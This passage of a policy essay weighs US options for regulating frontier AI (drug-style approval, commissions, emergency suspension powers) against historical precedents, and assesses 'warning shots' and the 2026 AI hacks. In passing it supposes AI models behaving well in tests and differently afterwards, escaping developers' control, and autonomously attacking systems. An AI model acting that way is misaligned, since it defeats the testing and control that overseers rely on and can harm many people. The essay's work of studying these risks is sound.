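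The administration has not been consistent, however. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said in 2026 that it was considering requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff then promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". George W. Bush also resisted creating the Department of Homeland Security until the political pressure after September 11 became too strong.

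Rivalry with China is the most common argument against American rules. Solender reports that Trump, in the September post that called the danger a hoax, claimed President Xi would do nothing to stand in AI's way. That was misleading, since China already requires security assessments before companies release AI services to the public. Rivalry also does not always prevent regulation. Fear of Soviet progress helped to pass the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although the Atomic Energy Commission then put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety. An AI regulator that Congress creates to beat China might also put promotion ahead of safety.

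Commercial interests matter more for AI than they did for nuclear power, embryo research or computer records. No private company was making money from reactors in 1954, and the Swedes who needed data licences had no organisation to oppose the requirement. AI developers already have large revenues, investors and political allies. The closest precedent may be patent medicines, whose makers and advertisers delayed a federal law for years and then largely escaped the one that passed.

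Disagreement over the evidence is harder to judge because it may fade. The Franklin Institute settled much of the argument over steamboat boilers by blowing up test boilers, but nobody can safely stage a loss of control over a frontier model.

AI has more of the helpful conditions than most of the early cases did. But a rich industry already sells the product that a regulator would restrict, an obstacle that nearly all the early cases lacked.

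### Could a regulator approve models as the FDA approves drugs?

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable. They define approval as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The table compares drugs with frontier AI on those conditions.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | One molecule | A model that its maker or its users can alter after release |
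| Known companies | Few enough to watch | Few at the top, many more that modify or deploy models |
| Ways to measure the risk | Large trials and well-known side effects | Tests that mostly cover dangers someone has already imagined |
| Tests that outsiders can observe | Registered trials in regulated hospitals | Mostly in the developers' own hands |
| Development that outsiders can observe | Hard to sell a secret medicine | Large training runs need data centres, which a regulator could monitor |

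They worry most about measurement. A liver specialist knows what liver damage looks like and can count the cases in a trial of thousands. Nobody has a comparable count for an AI system that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Regulators can test for scenarios they think of, but bank supervisors did that before 2008 and never tested for a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

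Staffing would also be difficult. Carpenter and Ezell cite an official figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, while Britain's AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff in 2025. Enforcement is imperfect even at the FDA. Five years after the agency approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do.

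Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that drug-style approval is impossible for AI. They describe lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, as a way for regulators to learn what to measure, and note that the American system for drugs took most of a century to develop. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), adds that AI rules may be easier to reverse than most, which would make them less risky to try. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning step by step has a serious weakness here, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

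David Cavers had similar doubts about drug licensing in the 1930s, but after the elixir deaths Congress adopted a form of it. A disaster may therefore lead the United States to adopt drug-style approval of AI models before anyone knows how to run it well.

### Commission, agency or neither

A 2025 essay in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that government should act before AI has its "Chernobyl moment", mainly out of concern for the industry. It cites a statistical estimate that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. These figures probably overstate the harm the accidents did, since American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the mid-1970s. The essay recommends more government testing, a central system for reporting incidents,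 and response plans agreed with companies in advance. It does not propose a new regulator, and it warns against "heavy-handed regulations".

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to set up a commission that would issue its first report within six months. Congressional leaders, former officials, developers and independent experts would be among the members, who would work out what the government should do and who should enforce it. Baird also thinks that some steps, such as placing independent reviewers inside the companies, should not wait for the report.

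Baird's precedents are the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. Both dealt mainly with intelligence agencies, so they are weak guides to regulating an industry. The banking commission of 1908 is a closer comparison, but Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until five years later, after a change of government. Still, a commission would leave Congress a finished plan to use when a policy window opens, and such plans have proved valuable in the past.

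Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart propose a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency and also handle competition and data protection. They argue that the government has relied for too long on laws written for other industries, and compare the result to badly patched software. They may be right about what a good regulator would need, but a broad agency draws more opposition than a narrow one. Pure-food bills failed for more than twenty years because each one offended some group of producers, and a fight over advertising killed the drug bill in 1936. An agency that polices search engines and data brokers as well as frontier models would face opposition from the owners of all three.

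Others think early rules do more harm than good. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an online essay, uses the example of propranolol, a heart medicine. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites experts who estimate that delays to this class of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that the FDA gets the blame when it approves a harmful drug but almost none when people die waiting for a good one. It adds that requiring approval for AI would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and might breach the constitutional protection of free speech.

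The point about delay is good, and thalidomide does not refute it. A fair judgement would weigh the lives the FDA saved in 1960 and 1961 against the lives lost while it delayed other drugs. But the argument applies mainly to a system in which every model needs permission before release. The FRONTIER Act would let developers release their models unless an official could show an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would delay very few useful products. The essay supports voluntary testing and a "rapid response to concrete threats", but responding rapidly to a company that refuses to cooperate would require some legal power.

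### Can a small incident do the work of a catastrophe?

*The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) argues that a warning shot will not by itself persuade governments in time, though many people who worry about AI hope one will. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. In her view an incident works as a warning only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

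In her main example, which is imaginary, an AI system that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people do not believe it.

A comment under the post quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who goes further and argues that whether an incident counts as a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. When an incident ends without serious harm, one person can see it as a narrow escape and another as proof that the safeguards work. People then joke about the behaviour and patch it, and it comes to seem normal.

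The precedents give some support to both answers. SpaceShipTwo's crash led to no passenger rules, and three partial reactor meltdowns before 1970 did not change who regulated reactors. But a near miss has sometimes been enough to change regulation, as thalidomide was in the United States, where a drug bill was already before Congress.

*warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives another example, the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which hurt nobody. Less than a year after its launch in 1957, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education. Sputnik makes warning shots look more likely to produce a regulator than they are, because Congress responded by giving money to schools and scientists, who were glad to have it, while a regulator restricts people, who usually object. Solender's examples of bipartisan laws after recent crises have the same bias, since two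 of the three mainly spent money, on infrastructure and on computer chips.

The AI hacks of 2026 come closest to a real test. They met Elmore's first two conditions fairly well. The companies themselves disclosed a string of autonomous attacks, as ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported in August, so there was little argument over whether AI was responsible. But policymakers disagreed on the next step. Members of Congress variously proposed a kill switch, containment rules, compulsory evaluations and a permit system, while the White House chose a voluntary accord. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had already listed how warning shots lead to useful change, and what past cases can teach about it, as research questions.

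It is too early to conclude that the hacks will not lead to legislation. Members of Congress were facing an election when the hacks happened, and a new Congress meets in January 2027. Press interest in famous environmental disasters lasted up to three years, so the hacks may still help a bill pass in 2027. They are unlikely to help one pass in 2029 unless there are more hacks.

### Too large or too fast to learn from

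A society can learn from a disaster only if people survive it with a working government, which is why Wiener doubts that societies can rely on experience for the very worst dangers. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week could meet the legal definition of a catastrophe, and Congress could learn from it. But an AI system that escaped human control everywhere might leave nobody able to pass a law. Many possible disasters fall between these two, and countries could recover from them, though only after terrible harm.

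Some writers think the decisive moment might not look like a disaster. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, describes a point of no return after which catastrophe is inevitable, although people may feel perfectly happy when they pass it. A warning would help only if it came before that point. No historical case can show whether such a point exists for AI. The post defines a convincing warning as one that makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. No accident in this history has turned so many legislators against an entire industry.

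Regulation can come too slowly even after a moderate disaster. The fastest new powers after the accidents described here took seven or eight months, and they went to agencies that already existed. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in ten weeks, but most new regulators took more than a year. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring approval because AI models are often replaced in 10 to 15 months. That turnover is equally an argument against waiting for an accident, because by the time a law passed a year later took effect, developers would have already replaced the model that caused it, probably with a more capable one.

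### What the record makes likely

Advisory and testing bodies are the easiest to create early, and the United States has had one since 2023. Congress will probably give it a basis in law, with roughly a two-in-three chance by January 2029, when the next president takes office. A House committee has already approved a bill for this, the companies benefit from the testing, and the body could not stop them from doing anything. Congress is also likely to create new committees on AI, which could hold hearings and draft laws but not regulate companies. Hickenlooper wants one in the Senate, and Representative Ted Lieu has privately proposed one for the House. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants a joint committee as well as compulsory independent evaluations, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

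A licensing agency that must approve each frontier model before release is unlikely without a catastrophe, perhaps a one-in-twenty chance by January 2029. Governments have licensed activities before any harm, but usually when the activity was new or small, or when the people doing it stood to gain from a licence. Frontier developers can already sell their products freely. The tests an approval system would rely on are also immature, which gives opponents a good argument whether or not they are self-interested.

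An emergency power to suspend a particular model has a better chance, perhaps one in four over the same period. It restricts nobody until something looks dangerous, a bipartisan bill already includes it, and the administration has shown through its use of export controls that it wants this power. The companies might prefer a law that sets deadlines and allows appeals over sudden orders from the White House. The power would probably go to an official in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so that official would have a milder form of the dual mandate.

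If investigators clearly traced a catastrophe to an AI system, strong new regulatory powers would more likely than not follow within about a year. Congress would probably give them to an existing office and use whatever bill was already drafted, as it did with drugs in 1938. The powers would target the kind of accident that had just happened. For example, if a released chatbot had helped a terrorist, legislators would want checks before release, which would do little about a model that escaped during testing.

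A disaster would be much less likely to produce an AI agency if its cause were disputed, its victims were foreign or the model belonged to the armed forces. The Sultana, Jamaica ginger and Covid-19 killed or injured large numbers of people without producing a new regulator. A catastrophe abroad would probably prompt Congress to act only if American companies were selling the same kind of model at home, as thalidomide's makers had hoped to do.

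These figures are judgements, and someone who gives more weight to the midterm results or expects more hacks in 2027 could reasonably double the estimate for emergency power. The White House could change the estimates faster than the midterm results or new hacks, because in the autumn it was considering whether to give its accord with the six companies legal force.
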